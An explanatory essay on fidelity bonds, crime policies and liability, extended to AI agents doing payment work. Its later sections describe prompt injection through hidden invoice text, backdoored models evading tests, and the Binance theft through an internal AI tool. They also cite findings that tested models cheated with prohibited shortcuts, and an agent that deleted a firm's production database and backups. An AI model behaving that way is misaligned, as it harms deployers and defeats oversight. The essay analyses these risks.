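# Fidelity Bonds, Crime Insurance and Liability for AI Agents

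## Insuring and containing trusted staff: the basic ideas

A fidelity bond pays an employer for losses caused by dishonest employees. Despite the name, it is now usually two-party insurance, and commercial firms tend to buy it as part of a crime policy, which also covers forgery, computer fraud and impersonation. Employers also divide up tasks so that nobody can move money unobserved, have sometimes required staff to post their own bonds, and can go to court. These protections developed around people, but AI systems can now do some of the same work with the same passwords and access to bank accounts. It is not obvious which of the protections still work when software does the job.

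A clerk in the accounts payable department of a mid-sized company checks suppliers' invoices, keeps their bank details up to date and can release a payment of up to $200,000 without anyone else's approval. Suppose the company loses $200,000 through a payment the clerk released. The clerk may have stolen the money, for instance by inventing a supplier whose bank account belongs to a cousin. A fraudster may have deceived the clerk, perhaps with an email that seemed to come from a real supplier and announced new bank details. Or the clerk may have made a mistake, such as paying an invoice twice to a supplier that then went bankrupt.

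The company loses $200,000 in every case, but its chances of recovering the money are very different. Fidelity cover is meant for theft. Deception may fall under other parts of a crime policy, which have their own conditions. The company usually bears the loss from a mistake. Dandelles (2022), in *Solving the Jigsaw Puzzle of Employee Dishonesty Claims*, says a claim investigation centers on whether someone misappropriated the money or the loss came from an accounting error or some other negligence. Fidelity bonds have not always been limited to dishonesty. Penniman (1911), in *Manual of Fidelity Insurance and Corporate Suretyship*, described bonds that covered only dishonesty, broader ones that also covered culpable negligence, and still broader ones that made good a shortage of grain or damage to goods that the employee could not have prevented. An insurer can therefore cover a clerk's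 mistakes, but this broader cover needs a different price.

### An AI agent in the clerk's chair

Now suppose the company gives the clerk's job to an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or credentials, with little step-by-step direction. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, describes such a system as at least one generative AI model and the "scaffolding software" around it. The model on its own only produces output such as text. The scaffolding connects that output to tools, so when the model writes a payment request in the right format, the bank receives it. NIST adds that firms can run these systems with little or no human oversight.

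The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the firm that uses the agent, here the clerk's old employer. An agent may have more than one developer, since one company often trains the model and another builds a payments product on top of it.

How do the three losses look now? The mistake carries over without much trouble: an agent can pay an invoice twice. Deception carries over too, but it takes an extra form. Prompt injection is text placed in a message, page or file that an AI agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. A fraudster might send an invoice with a line of tiny white type telling whoever processes it to pay a different account. A human clerk would never see the line, or would find it bizarre. A language model receives the deployer's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which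 parts it should obey. The clerk has to believe a lie before the money moves, whereas the agent may only have to follow an order from the wrong person. (NIST uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through data of this kind; how often they work is a matter for later.)

Theft is harder to apply to AI agents, which have no relatives to pass money to and nothing to spend it on. The nearest equivalent in NIST's list of risks is a model that nobody has tampered with but that still does harm, either through "specification gaming", which is satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or by pursuing an objective that its developer and deployer never intended. NIST also lists backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody deliberately planted in the model. A backdoored agent is a bit like a clerk who was working for a gang before the company hired them, and the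 real thief is whoever planted the backdoor.

### Insurance, bonds, controls and liability

An employer can buy insurance against theft by its staff. The company pays a premium, and if a clerk steals, the insurer pays the company. The insurance does not physically stop the clerk from stealing. The insurer collects enough from many employers to pay the few that suffer a theft, and it tries to avoid covering bad risks. In Penniman's day, insurers looked into an applicant's associates, debts, habits and income, and wanted a good record from former employers, covering ten years if possible. They preferred married men, unless the salary was too small to support their dependants. For an AI agent, an insurer would first have to settle whether a policy covering theft by employees applies to the agent. Because the agent has no debts or associates, the insurer would then have to study other things,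 such as test results and how the same model had behaved at other firms.

A bond, in the original sense, gives a clerk something to lose. The clerk deposits money or finds a surety, a person or company that promises to repay the employer for any theft and may then recover the money from the clerk. A clerk who steals $200,000 owes that sum to the surety once the surety has repaid the employer. In *Surety Rate-Making* (1938), Lunt refused to call suretyship insurance because of this right of recovery, though he conceded that fidelity bonds resembled insurance more than most other bonds did. An AI agent has no savings or salary, so its developer or deployer would have to put up the stake. The bond would then influence that company's behaviour directly and the agent's only indirectly.

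Internal controls work before a loss occurs. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person or system can both commit and conceal a wrongful act. For example, one employee sets up suppliers, another releases payments, and a third compares the books with the bank statement. Dual control requires two parties to approve or perform the same sensitive act, such as signing any payment above $10,000. Either rule would have made the clerk's theft harder, and might have caught the fraud and the mistake as well. Preventing concealment matters as much as preventing the theft itself. Lunt mentions a $3 million bank loss discovered in 1931, twenty-eight years after the defaulter began.

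Insurers have pushed for such controls from early on. Penniman reported that surety companies would not write fidelity bonds unless the employer adopted proper accounting, with regular audits, and he listed countersigned checks among the safeguards they looked for. He was in the surety business, and his claim that hardly any accurate accounting existed before surety companies sounds like salesmanship, but the demand for audits is easy to believe because the insurer's own money was at risk. Of the four devices, controls look the easiest to apply to AI agents. A payment system that refuses any transfer above $10,000 without a second approval will do so whether a person or a program requests it. Dual control is weaker here, however, because it assumes that the two approvers will not make the same error, and two copies of one model may well do so.

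Legal liability determines who must pay when no contract does. A clerk who steals the money owes it back, and so does an outside fraudster, if anyone can find them. If the $200,000 belonged to a customer, the customer can claim against the company. If an AI agent does the clerk's job, nobody can sue it, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could seize. Any claim must be made against the deployer, the developer or an attacker, and the rules for choosing among them are unsettled. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) named "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced guidance on agentic AI issued with five partner agencies.

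### What the insurance words mean

First-party insurance pays for the insured's own losses, while third-party insurance pays for claims that others bring against the insured. The insurer NYCM illustrates the difference with car insurance, where collision cover pays to repair your own car after you hit a wall and liability cover pays the person whose car you damaged. Fidelity cover is first-party, so it protects the company whose clerk stole from it. The US Social Security Administration (2014) explains in its guidance on such bonds that only the insured may claim or receive the money. As partial exceptions, policies generally cover property the company holds for other people, and insurers increasingly offer an extension for employees who steal from clients, according to Dandelles.

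Fidelity bonds mostly do not cover lawsuits from outsiders, though their classification can suggest otherwise. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists fidelity under casualty insurance, which it describes as a form of liability insurance. The distinction matters for AI agents because a firm whose agent loses a customer's money needs a different contract from one whose agent loses the firm's own money.

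The limit is the most an insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of the loss that the insured bears. Suppose the company has a limit of $1 million for each loss and a deductible of $25,000. If the clerk steals $200,000, the insurer pays $175,000. If the limit were $100,000 and the deductible came off the loss before the limit applied, the insurer would pay $100,000 and the company would bear the other $100,000. Some policies also have an aggregate limit, which the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Glossary* defines as the most the insurer will pay for all covered losses over a set period, usually a year. An AI agent that repeats the same error on every invoice could reach an aggregate limit much faster than a clerk, who rarely steals enough times in a year to reach it.

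An exclusion is a term that removes cover for a loss that would otherwise be insured. The bonds in the Social Security Administration's guidance, for example, do not cover losses caused by the insured's owners or partners. In most American jurisdictions, according to Dandelles, the company must first show that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies.

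Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. Penniman used the phrase to mean the character of the bonded person, and he rated delivery drivers poorly on it. In the modern sense, the hazard lies with the employer. A company with generous theft cover may not bother to require a second signature, and one with generous AI cover may give its agent wider access to the bank account. Insurers can reduce this hazard with a deductible, which leaves some of the company's own money at stake, or by making such controls a condition of the policy.

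Subrogation is the insurer's right, after paying a claim, to pursue whoever caused the loss. Lunt reported that one large surety company recovered an average of 23.6% of what it had paid out over fifteen years, with a low of about 17% in 1931 and a high of 37.5% in 1927. At the average rate, the insurer in the example would recover about $41,000 of its $175,000. The figure covers surety bonds of all kinds, although Lunt presumed that fidelity losses made up most of the recoveries, and it leaves out the cost of collecting. Sometimes the thief repaid, but Lunt thought the money came more often from people who had agreed to indemnify the surety or had some other interest in the matter. An AI agent cannot repay anything and has no family to repay on its behalf. An insurer also cannot normally sue its own policyholder, which here is the deployer, so it can pursue only the developer and the fraudster,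 if there was one.

### From personal sureties to crime policies

For a long time, a clerk's surety was a wealthy friend or relative. Penniman traced the first recorded attempt at something more organised to a society formed in London in 1720 to guarantee hired servants. The National Archives' *Records relating to the Guarantee Society* credit that society, a later London firm, with the first fidelity insurance proper. Henry Rodgers, a Bank of England official, had the idea after seeing people stand surety for friends and relatives who let them down. He and a colleague gathered data from bankers, brewers and others, and the society opened for business in June 1840. It insured the employers of postmasters, bank staff and telegraph workers against embezzlement. New York passed a law allowing such companies in 1853, but by Penniman's account nobody formed one under it until 1876, and that company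 wrote no fidelity business until 1880.

These early contracts had three parties: the employee, or principal, who owed a duty of honesty; the employer, or obligee, to whom the employee owed it; and the surety, who guaranteed the employee's honesty. Each employee needed a separate agreement, which Dandelles describes as fairly cumbersome, and the industry moved towards a two-party contract between insurer and employer. But as late as 1938, Lunt insisted that the employee was the principal on every fidelity bond, even where a single document covered the entire staff and named no one.

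That single document is the blanket bond, which covers all employees up to the stated amount. A schedule bond covers only the employees it names. *Bankers blanket bond insurance* (Dinnie, 2023) dates the bankers' version to 1911, while Lunt says the first American companies began writing it in the summer of 1915. Both can be right if the product began abroad, and Lunt mentions that many big American banks once bought theirs in London. The first five American companies shared every risk equally because they had no loss records to base a price on. Bank blanket bonds covered robbery, forgery and unexplained disappearance as well as employee dishonesty, which accounted for 60% of losses under bankers' and brokers' blanket bonds in 1936. Forgery by outsiders accounted for 16%.

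Under the old named bonds, the employee ordinarily filled in and signed an application listing debts and previous jobs. An AI agent could not have completed that process. A blanket policy needs no list of names, so the cover continues when a company replaces one clerk with another. Whether it also continues when the replacement is an AI agent depends on how the policy defines an employee.

Other businesses wanted the same protection as banks. Duke's *History and Development of Mercantile Crime Policies* dates the first stand-alone policy for them, the Comprehensive Dishonesty, Disappearance and Destruction Policy, to 1940, and the Blanket Crime Policy that followed to 1957. Insurers modelled both on the bank bonds. In the mid-1980s two American industry bodies that draft standard policies, the Insurance Services Office and the Surety Association of America, issued commercial crime forms together.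 The American Bar Association's *Annotated Commercial Crime Insurance Policy* describes how their wordings have diverged since 2000. The Surety Association's form kept the older cover for employee dishonesty, which requires manifest intent, meaning that the employee meant both to cause the loss and to benefit themselves or someone else. The Insurance Services Office's form refers to employee theft. Dandelles expects a loss from a bookkeeper stealing cash to satisfy either version. The difference could matter a good deal for an AI agent, which can move money but may not intend to cause a loss or benefit anyone.

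## How a fidelity bond or crime policy pays a claim

A bookkeeper at a plumbing wholesaler sets up a fictitious supplier, gives it her own bank account number and approves its invoices herself. Over four years she makes forty payments of $16,000 to it, a total of $640,000. The wholesaler has a crime policy with a $500,000 limit and a $25,000 deductible. Even when the theft is this clear, the wholesaler has to establish who took the money, what it lost, when it found out and how the scheme worked. Dandelles recommends that claim handlers address these questions in that order.

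The wording used here comes mostly from the Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021), a standard American form. Its number is CR 00 22 06 22, and the last four digits give the edition date, June 2022. Insurers amend the standard text, so an actual policy may differ. The employee theft clause covers money, securities and other property that the company loses directly through theft by an employee, and lawyers have disputed almost every part of it.

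### Who acted, and whose property it was

Under this form, an employee is a natural person (a human being) whom the company pays directly and has the right to direct and control. The bookkeeper qualifies, as would a temporary worker who filled in for her while she was on leave. Cover continues for thirty days after an employee leaves, unless the company dismissed them for dishonesty. Independent contractors generally do not qualify, so if the wholesaler had used a self-employed accountant, the clause would probably not have covered the same forty payments. Some insurers agree to add certain contractors, and Dandelles notes that courts often consider what the person actually did, not only what the contract says.

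The company does not have to identify the thief. If three people shared the password to the payment system, it could claim by showing that one of them must have done it. The optional cover for theft from clients does require the company to identify the employee. Theft by owners or partners is also excluded, and some courts extend this idea to an employee who dominates a company so completely that nobody there controls them.

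The company must also own the property, lease it, hold it for someone else or have been legally liable for it before the loss. Money in a customer's account can therefore count. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Financial institution crime insurance claims experience from the US* describes a case in which a bank employee stole from customers' accounts and the court readily found that the bank itself had suffered a direct loss. The Fifth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, ruled that a company called Cooper could not claim for the loss of money it had lent to fraudsters, because it no longer owned the money once it had made the loan.

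### What the company lost and what it gets back

"Other property" means tangible things with intrinsic value, such as the wholesaler's copper pipe. It does not include computer programs or electronic data, so the clause would not cover a bookkeeper's theft of the customer list, however valuable.

The bookkeeper's invoices were entirely fictitious, so the loss is easy to calculate. Losses from kickbacks are harder to calculate because the company usually gets something for its money. Dandelles cites a 2015 New Jersey case in which the court allowed coverage for the kickbacks an employee had received from a supplier, but not for the padded prices the employer had paid for legitimate services. A more recent case seems to have gone better for the employer. Rosanes, in *Cargill sues insurer over failure to pay $45 million*, describes a claim by the agricultural company Cargill that two employees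 had colluded with a vendor to overcharge it. In October 2025 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer to pay more than $42 million, according to Law360's case page, *Cargill, Incorporated v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, Pa*.

The next step is to count the losses. The Insurance Services Office form treats everything one employee does as a single "occurrence", even if the acts are unrelated or some of them came before the policy began. This helps the wholesaler, because if each payment were a separate occurrence, each would fall below the $25,000 deductible and the insurer would owe nothing. With a much bigger theft, the rule would help the insurer, because the wholesaler could collect the policy limit only once.

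The insurer subtracts the deductible from the loss before applying the limit. That leaves $615,000, which is more than the limit, so the insurer pays the full $500,000 limit and the wholesaler bears the other $140,000 of the loss.

Now suppose the bookkeeper sells her house and hands over $200,000, and recovering the money costs $20,000. Under the form, the remaining $180,000 first reimburses the company for covered loss above the limit, then the insurer for what it paid, and finally the company for its deductible.

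| Part of the $640,000 loss | Who bears it at first | Repaid from the $180,000 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 above the limit | Company | $115,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 insurance payment | Insurer | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| $25,000 deductible | Company | $0 | $25,000 |

The company would get back none of its deductible until net recoveries passed $615,000. The policy also would not cover the cost of proving the claim. If the company hired a forensic accountant for $30,000, it could recover that fee from the bookkeeper only after everyone listed in the table had been repaid.

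### When the company discovered the theft

This edition is a "discovery form", which applies to losses the company discovers during the policy period, however long ago the theft took place. This is useful for embezzlement, which can go on for years. Banks' bonds were originally "loss sustained" forms, which applied only if the loss itself occurred during the policy period.

Only the knowledge of people listed in the form counts as discovery. They include the company's directors, officers and insurance risk manager, and the most senior employee at each site. Discovery occurs when one of them first knows enough facts that a reasonable person would assume there has been, or will be, a covered loss, even if the amount is unknown. If a warehouse hand remarks in March that nothing ever arrives from one of the suppliers, and the finance director notices in May that this supplier shares a bank account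 with the bookkeeper, the discovery date is in May. The company must then notify the insurer as soon as possible and deliver a detailed, sworn proof of loss within 120 days. The insurer can examine the books and question the company's representatives under oath.

The exact date of discovery can decide a claim. In the Third Circuit's *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Fidelity & Deposit Co. of MD* (2000), a savings bank called City Federal had a $5 million bond that expired on March 22, 1989. A company that had borrowed from one of the bank's subsidiaries had been diverting money it owed. The company's president admitted this in December 1988 to a loan officer, who did not report it to City Federal. The bank's senior staff learned of the fraud only in late February. Its lawyers interviewed the people involved, found them evasive and sent the insurer a notice of possible loss two days before the bond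 expired.

The insurer argued that the bank had only suspicions at that point, and the trial judge agreed. The Third Circuit reversed. It accepted that a mere suspicion of dishonesty is not discovery, but it described the threshold as low and thought a jury could find that the bank had met it, partly because the bank already knew that the loan officer had concealed a confession of fraud. The bond required notice within thirty days of discovery, and the court recognised that this put an insured company in an awkward position, since it could be too late if it waited for proof or too early if it wrote at the first sign of trouble.

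### Dishonesty with manifest intent

The policy covers only certain kinds of wrongdoing, so coverage depends on how the scheme worked. The older dishonesty wording requires manifest intent both to cause the loss and to benefit the employee or someone else. The benefit must also be improper, so salaries, bonuses and commissions do not count. The bookkeeper clearly meets this standard, because the wholesaler lost every dollar she gained.

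This cumbersome wording exists because of bad loans. Earlier bonds covered loss through any dishonest act, and courts interpreted dishonesty so broadly that, in the insurers' view, the bonds were turning into credit insurance. A lender could relabel a loan officer's poor decisions as dishonesty and claim the losses from its insurer. The Surety Association of America responded in 1976 by adding the manifest intent requirement, but it did not define the phrase, and courts have since developed three tests for it.

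Under the objective test, a court looks at the natural consequences of what the employee did and ignores their state of mind. The substantial-certainty test requires more: the employee must have known that the loss was practically bound to follow, though they need not have wanted it. The specific-intent test is the hardest for an employer to meet, because the employee must have acted for the purpose of causing the loss and obtaining the benefit. (The boundaries are blurry. Some judges treat substantial certainty as a version of the objective test.)

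The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Susquehanna Bancshares, Inc. v. Nat. Union Fire Ins. Co* (1995) shows how much can depend on this choice. Marvin Rice ran the installment loan department of a small bank, which lost more than $1.4 million on loans to seventeen truckers. Rice had a lending limit of $20,000 but made loans of close to $70,000. He also extended due dates without charging the usual fee and refinanced overdue loans to keep them off the delinquency list. Both sides agreed that he gained nothing himself. The bank would very probably have won if the court had considered only what the bank asked it to, which was whether Rice had done these acts and whether their natural result was to harm the bank and benefit somebody else.

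The court refused, holding that judges should look for the employee's true purpose, using all the evidence, including the employee's own testimony. Rice had testified that he was trying to rescue troubled loans. The extensions were recorded openly in the bank's daily exception book, and in its own files the bank blamed his poor judgment. The insurer therefore won. One judge endorsed the substantial-certainty test in a separate opinion but reached the same result, because a merely probable loss does not satisfy that test either.

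In 1989, a federal judge had ruled for a Virginia bank on fairly similar facts. One of the bank's executives had lent heavily to a struggling business, then lent it more and falsified the record of a payment. The insurer argued that he was trying to help the bank by preventing a default, but the judge inferred his intent from the probable consequences of his acts.

An employee who is substantially certain that a loss is coming but still hopes to avoid it does not specifically intend it. In *Leucadia*, a 1988 Third Circuit case, a lending manager had misstated the value of collateral by nearly $2 million. The court thought a jury could have concluded that he knew his employer was substantially certain to lose money. The insurer still won because he had been trying, however misguidedly, to save the employer from a larger loss.

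In 2000, the Third Circuit counted three federal appeals courts that used substantial certainty and three others that required a specific purpose. A New York state court has also adopted substantial certainty, in *Keybank N.A. v National Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA*, although the federal appeals court that covers New York was among those requiring a specific purpose. The two tests differ less in practice than their labels suggest, because nobody can observe intent directly and even courts that require a specific purpose let juries infer it from reckless conduct and the surrounding circumstances.

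### Theft and the Cargill decision

The newer wording requires theft instead of manifest intent. The Insurance Services Office form defines theft as "the unlawful taking of property to the deprivation of the Insured". The definition does not mention the employee's purpose or any benefit to them, and it leaves open what makes a taking unlawful and what counts as a taking at all. Dandelles reports that some courts decide whether a taking was unlawful by applying state criminal law, while others consider what an ordinary policyholder would regard as unlawful.

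About $22 million depended on the second question in the Eighth Circuit's *National Union v. Cargill* (2023), an earlier dispute between the same company and insurer as in the kickback case. Diane Backis sold grain for Cargill in Albany, New York. From about 2008 she overstated to the company what local buyers would pay and entered false contracts in the accounts to match. Cargill kept sending grain from the Midwest by rail. Backis sold it for less than the recorded price and altered the books to hide the difference. She also diverted about $3.1 million into her own bank accounts.

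Cargill and the insurer jointly hired an investigator, whose findings were binding under the policy. After two and a half years, the investigator put the loss at $32.1 million, most of it freight costs. The insurer accepted that the $3.1 million was stolen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota pointed out in *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburg, Pa. v. Cargill Inc* (2021) that this concession cost the insurer nothing, because the policy had a $10 million deductible. If the rest of the loss also counted as theft, the insurer owed $32.1 million less the deductible, or about $22.1 million.

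The insurer argued that Backis had not taken the grain, because she never seized it and the freight money went to the carriers. The Eighth Circuit ruled for Cargill. Both sides had accepted a dictionary definition under which a taking can be an implicit transfer of control, and Backis controlled the pricing and the records and had lied to get the grain shipped. It did not matter that the carriers received the freight money, because the policy covered Cargill's loss, not Backis's gain. The insurer also wanted to investigate her motives, but the judges found no explanation of how her intentions could change the policy's meaning, though they would have been central under the older wording.

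This is a generous reading of "taking". One could just as easily say that Backis tricked Cargill into wasting $29 million on freight, and courts have not always read the word so broadly. In *Pine Belt*, a New Jersey case that the insurer relied on, a car dealership's employee falsified customers' credit applications and the dealership ended up liable to the lender. The judge found no taking because the employee had never controlled the money that the dealership paid out. The Minnesota trial judge distinguished that case on the question of control. That seems right, but it makes the outcome of such claims depend heavily on the employee's job description.

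The two wordings also produce different results when staff cheat to increase their own pay. *Compliance, crimes, and coverage* (Fehling, Ahmad and Revis, 2023) describes a Texas case in which a tax firm's employee falsified information on clients' returns and so earned larger commissions. The court called this an unlawful taking, even though he had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and money laundering rather than theft. The firm would have struggled to recover its loss under the dishonesty wording, because commissions are among the benefits that wording does not count.

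### Whether the loss was direct

Both wordings require the loss to result directly from the employee's act. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Employee Dishonesty* (2008), many courts overlook the word "directly" because they are preoccupied with manifest intent. Among courts that do consider it, some hold that "direct means direct", so the employee's act must itself deplete the employer's funds. Others accept proximate cause, which is satisfied if the act sets off an unbroken chain of events that ends in the loss.

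The bookkeeper's transfers meet either standard. Disputes usually arise when a loss first falls on an outsider, who then recovers it from the employer. *Key issues with employee dishonesty and employee theft coverage* discusses *Direct Mortgage*, a 2008 decision from Utah in which a lending company sought reimbursement from its insurer for payments it had made to financial institutions. The judge adopted the strict reading and ruled against the company, reasoning that a fidelity bond is not liability insurance and that the losses were too contingent. The Eighth Circuit took a more relaxed view in a 2015 case about a bank employee who defrauded investors. It treated the bank's liability to them as a direct loss because the employee's acts would necessarily make the bank liable.

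In *Cargill*, no outsider came between the fraud and the loss, but the insurer argued that the company's own decision to ship the grain broke the causal chain. The court disagreed because the fraud was meant to induce that decision. Fehling and colleagues, who represent policyholders, conclude that courts often read "directly" broadly, though *Direct Mortgage* shows that some judges do not.

Courts commonly interpret ambiguous wording in favour of the party that did not draft the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota resolved any remaining doubts in Cargill's favour. But according to PropertyCasualty360, a Wisconsin court declined to do this for a bankers' blanket bond because banks and insurers had developed the form together, so neither side needed the extra protection.

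### Exclusions and the end of cover for a known thief

Even when a theft is proven, the exclusion for indirect loss can bar recovery of income that the company would have earned if it had kept its money, and of most damages that it owes to others. Suppose the bookkeeper's thefts left the wholesaler unable to pay a real supplier on time, and the supplier charged a $12,000 late fee. Even a court that accepted proximate cause might refuse to make the insurer pay the fee. The exclusion does not apply to compensatory damages that arise directly from a covered loss.

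The Insurance Services Office form also excludes a loss whose existence or amount the company can prove only through an inventory or profit-and-loss computation. If the wholesaler's records show 1,000 valves and a count finds 800, somebody may have stolen 200, but a clerk may have miscounted or a delivery may never have arrived. If separate evidence, such as camera footage, proves that there was a loss, the company may use its inventory records to support the amount. Dandelles finds that some courts applying such exclusions bar these calculations outright, while others admit them only after conclusive proof of dishonesty.

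The policy excludes any loss "involving" virtual currency, so a company whose treasurer steals its bitcoin clearly has no cover. If a bookkeeper steals dollars and then buys bitcoin with them, the exclusion probably does not apply, because the company lost dollars, but an insurer could argue that the loss still "involved" virtual currency. The employee theft clause also does not cover trading losses, so it would not help a firm with a rogue trader.

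The harshest provisions apply to employees the company already knows to be dishonest. If a director or another person on the discovery list knew before the policy began that an employee had stolen, the policy excludes any loss that employee causes. If the company finds out later, cover for that employee ends immediately. It ends even if only the human resources department knows, although this would not count as discovery of a loss. These provisions apply however small the earlier dishonesty was, and even if it occurred in a previous job.

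Suppose that in her first month the bookkeeper had claimed $90 for a taxi ride she never took, and that human resources gave her a warning and kept her on. If the claim was a deliberate lie, it was a dishonest act, and her cover ended when human resources learned of it. The company would then have no insurance for the $640,000, although its other staff would remain covered. The insurer covers new employees automatically, with no notice and no extra premium until the policy period ends, so it has no chance to assess each of them. The termination clause, though it looks severe for a $90 lie, stops a company from keeping a known thief in a job with access to the bank account at the insurer's expense.

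The two provisions overlap because courts disagreed about older bonds. Some held that a bond never began to cover a known thief, while others reasoned that a bond cannot "terminate" before it exists. The insurer can also end cover for a particular employee, without proving dishonesty, by giving at least thirty days' notice.

### Where the law requires a bond

Most employers can choose whether to buy this protection. An important American exception is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which requires a fidelity bond for many pension and welfare plans. A plan's money is held for its members, who do not choose its insurance, so there is a good case for not leaving the choice to the employer.

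The Insurance Services Office form sets out the minimum cover, which is 10% of the funds handled, with a floor of $1,000 and a ceiling of $500,000, or $1 million if the plan holds the employer's own securities. A plan that handles $3 million needs $300,000 of cover. One that handles $8 million needs $500,000, or $800,000 if some of its assets are shares in the employer. Because of the ceiling, a plan with $1 billion and no employer securities needs cover equal to only 0.05% of its assets.

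The form protects these plans in a separate clause that is more generous than ordinary employee theft cover. The clause applies to fraud or dishonesty by the people who run the plan or handle its money, and it does not require manifest intent. It has no deductible. If the chosen limit is below the legal minimum when someone discovers a loss, the insurer raises it automatically. A plan has up to a year after the policy ends to discover a loss, compared with up to sixty days for the employer's own losses. Either period can end early if replacement insurance begins.

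## How AI agents are manipulated or exceed their instructions

Employee theft cover depends on who took the property and, under the older wording, on what they meant to do. Both are harder to establish if the plumbing wholesaler replaces its bookkeeper with an AI agent that reads invoices, maintains the supplier list and releases payments. The agent could lose the wholesaler's money in four main ways. An outsider could manipulate it while it works. Somebody could have tampered with its training data, the model itself or its tools before the wholesaler switched it on. It could overreach, which means doing something nobody authorised in order to finish its task. Or it could make an error.

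| Kind of loss | Example at the wholesaler | Nearest human counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An invoice contains a hidden order to pay a different account | A clerk whom a fraudster fools | The fraudster can practise on the same model beforehand |
| Tampering | A planted flaw makes the agent approve anything from one supplier | A clerk who took the job on behalf of a gang | The same flaw can reach every firm that installs the model or tool |
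| Overreach | The agent gets locked out and uses a manager's password that it finds in a file | An employee who breaks rules to get the job done | The agent has no job or reputation to lose |
| Error | The agent pays an invoice twice | A clerk who does the same | The agent can repeat the error thousands of times before anyone looks |

### Why a model may obey an invoice

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the wholesaler's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text. Developers label each part by source and train the model to give the wholesaler's instructions more weight. But the labels are themselves input, and the training only creates a tendency, so a sentence in the invoice can still change what the model does next.

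Older software had a similar problem. Some websites used to mix their database commands with whatever customers typed into a form, so a carefully worded entry could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the commands and the customer's text separately. That fix is hard to apply to agents, because an agent is useful only if the documents it reads affect what it does. It should pay later if the invoice allows sixty days, and it should probably hold a payment if the supplier writes that half the valves are on back order. A request to use a new bank account might come from a fraudster or from a supplier that has changed banks, and the agent has to judge which, as the bookkeeper did.

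A fraudster is in a better position against an AI agent than against a human bookkeeper, who becomes suspicious after a few attempts. The fraudster can often buy access to the same model and practise in private. The agent may also have no record of last week's failed attempt unless its deployer has given it a memory.

### How often manipulation succeeds

The best-known public test, now fairly old, was a contest run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Members of the public tried to make AI agents carry out 44 harmful behaviours. The agents used 22 models, whose identities the organisers hid during the contest. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded.

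That is 3.4% of attempts, but the figure could understate or overstate the risk. Many of the failures were presumably rough drafts, so a practised attacker might do much better. Persistence also helps. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, twenty attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. On the other hand, the organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for breaking the models, whereas most people who send invoices are not trying to attack anything. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, which suggests that attacking the agents of early 2025 did not take a large budget. Firms now use much newer models, so 3.4% is a poor estimate of today's risk.

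### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes the account that Binance published five days later. In September a fake recruiter contacted a Binance software engineer, who downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer during a second interview. On October 20 the attacker used that computer to reach the AI tool, and through the tool compromised the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets where Binance stores its cryptocurrency. One of those computers held a credential for deploying software, which the attacker used on October 29 to start the transfers.

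The transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), and Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the assets. Even if the company recovers all of that, it will have lost almost $3.5 billion. Within hours of the theft, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from a reserve fund and its own money.

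It is unclear whether anyone deceived the AI tool. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but Muncaster writes only that the attacker "accessed" the tool from the engineer's computer. The attackers certainly deceived the engineer, and they may then have used the tool just as the engineer could have, without deceiving it. The tool's permissions were enough to let an attacker reach two colleagues' machines, and Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls.

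In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI model. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal had a commercial reason to emphasize the fake interview. His focus on the AI tool instead is a little more persuasive as a result.

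The attackers had also tried tampering with software. In June one of the wallet engineers clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's job. An AI agent that installs its own tools could make the same mistake. Tampering with the model itself may be even harder to detect. A deployer testing for planted behaviour does not know what triggers it, so a doctored model could pass every test.

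### Cheating without an attacker

Agents can also break rules without anyone urging them to. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tasks that the institute set for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each task with clear rules and an intended solution. All five models tried to get around the rules with shortcuts, workarounds or explicitly prohibited actions.

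The 2025 contest measured how often people could make a model misbehave, while the institute looked for cheating while a model did its assigned task. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. The wholesaler would have reason to care about both, because its agent will read strangers' invoices and will also run into obstacles, such as an expired password, during routine work.

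### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026 an agent ran into such an obstacle at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to April 24. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database (the live one customers relied on) and its backups. The agent did this with a single command to Railway, which hosted the data.

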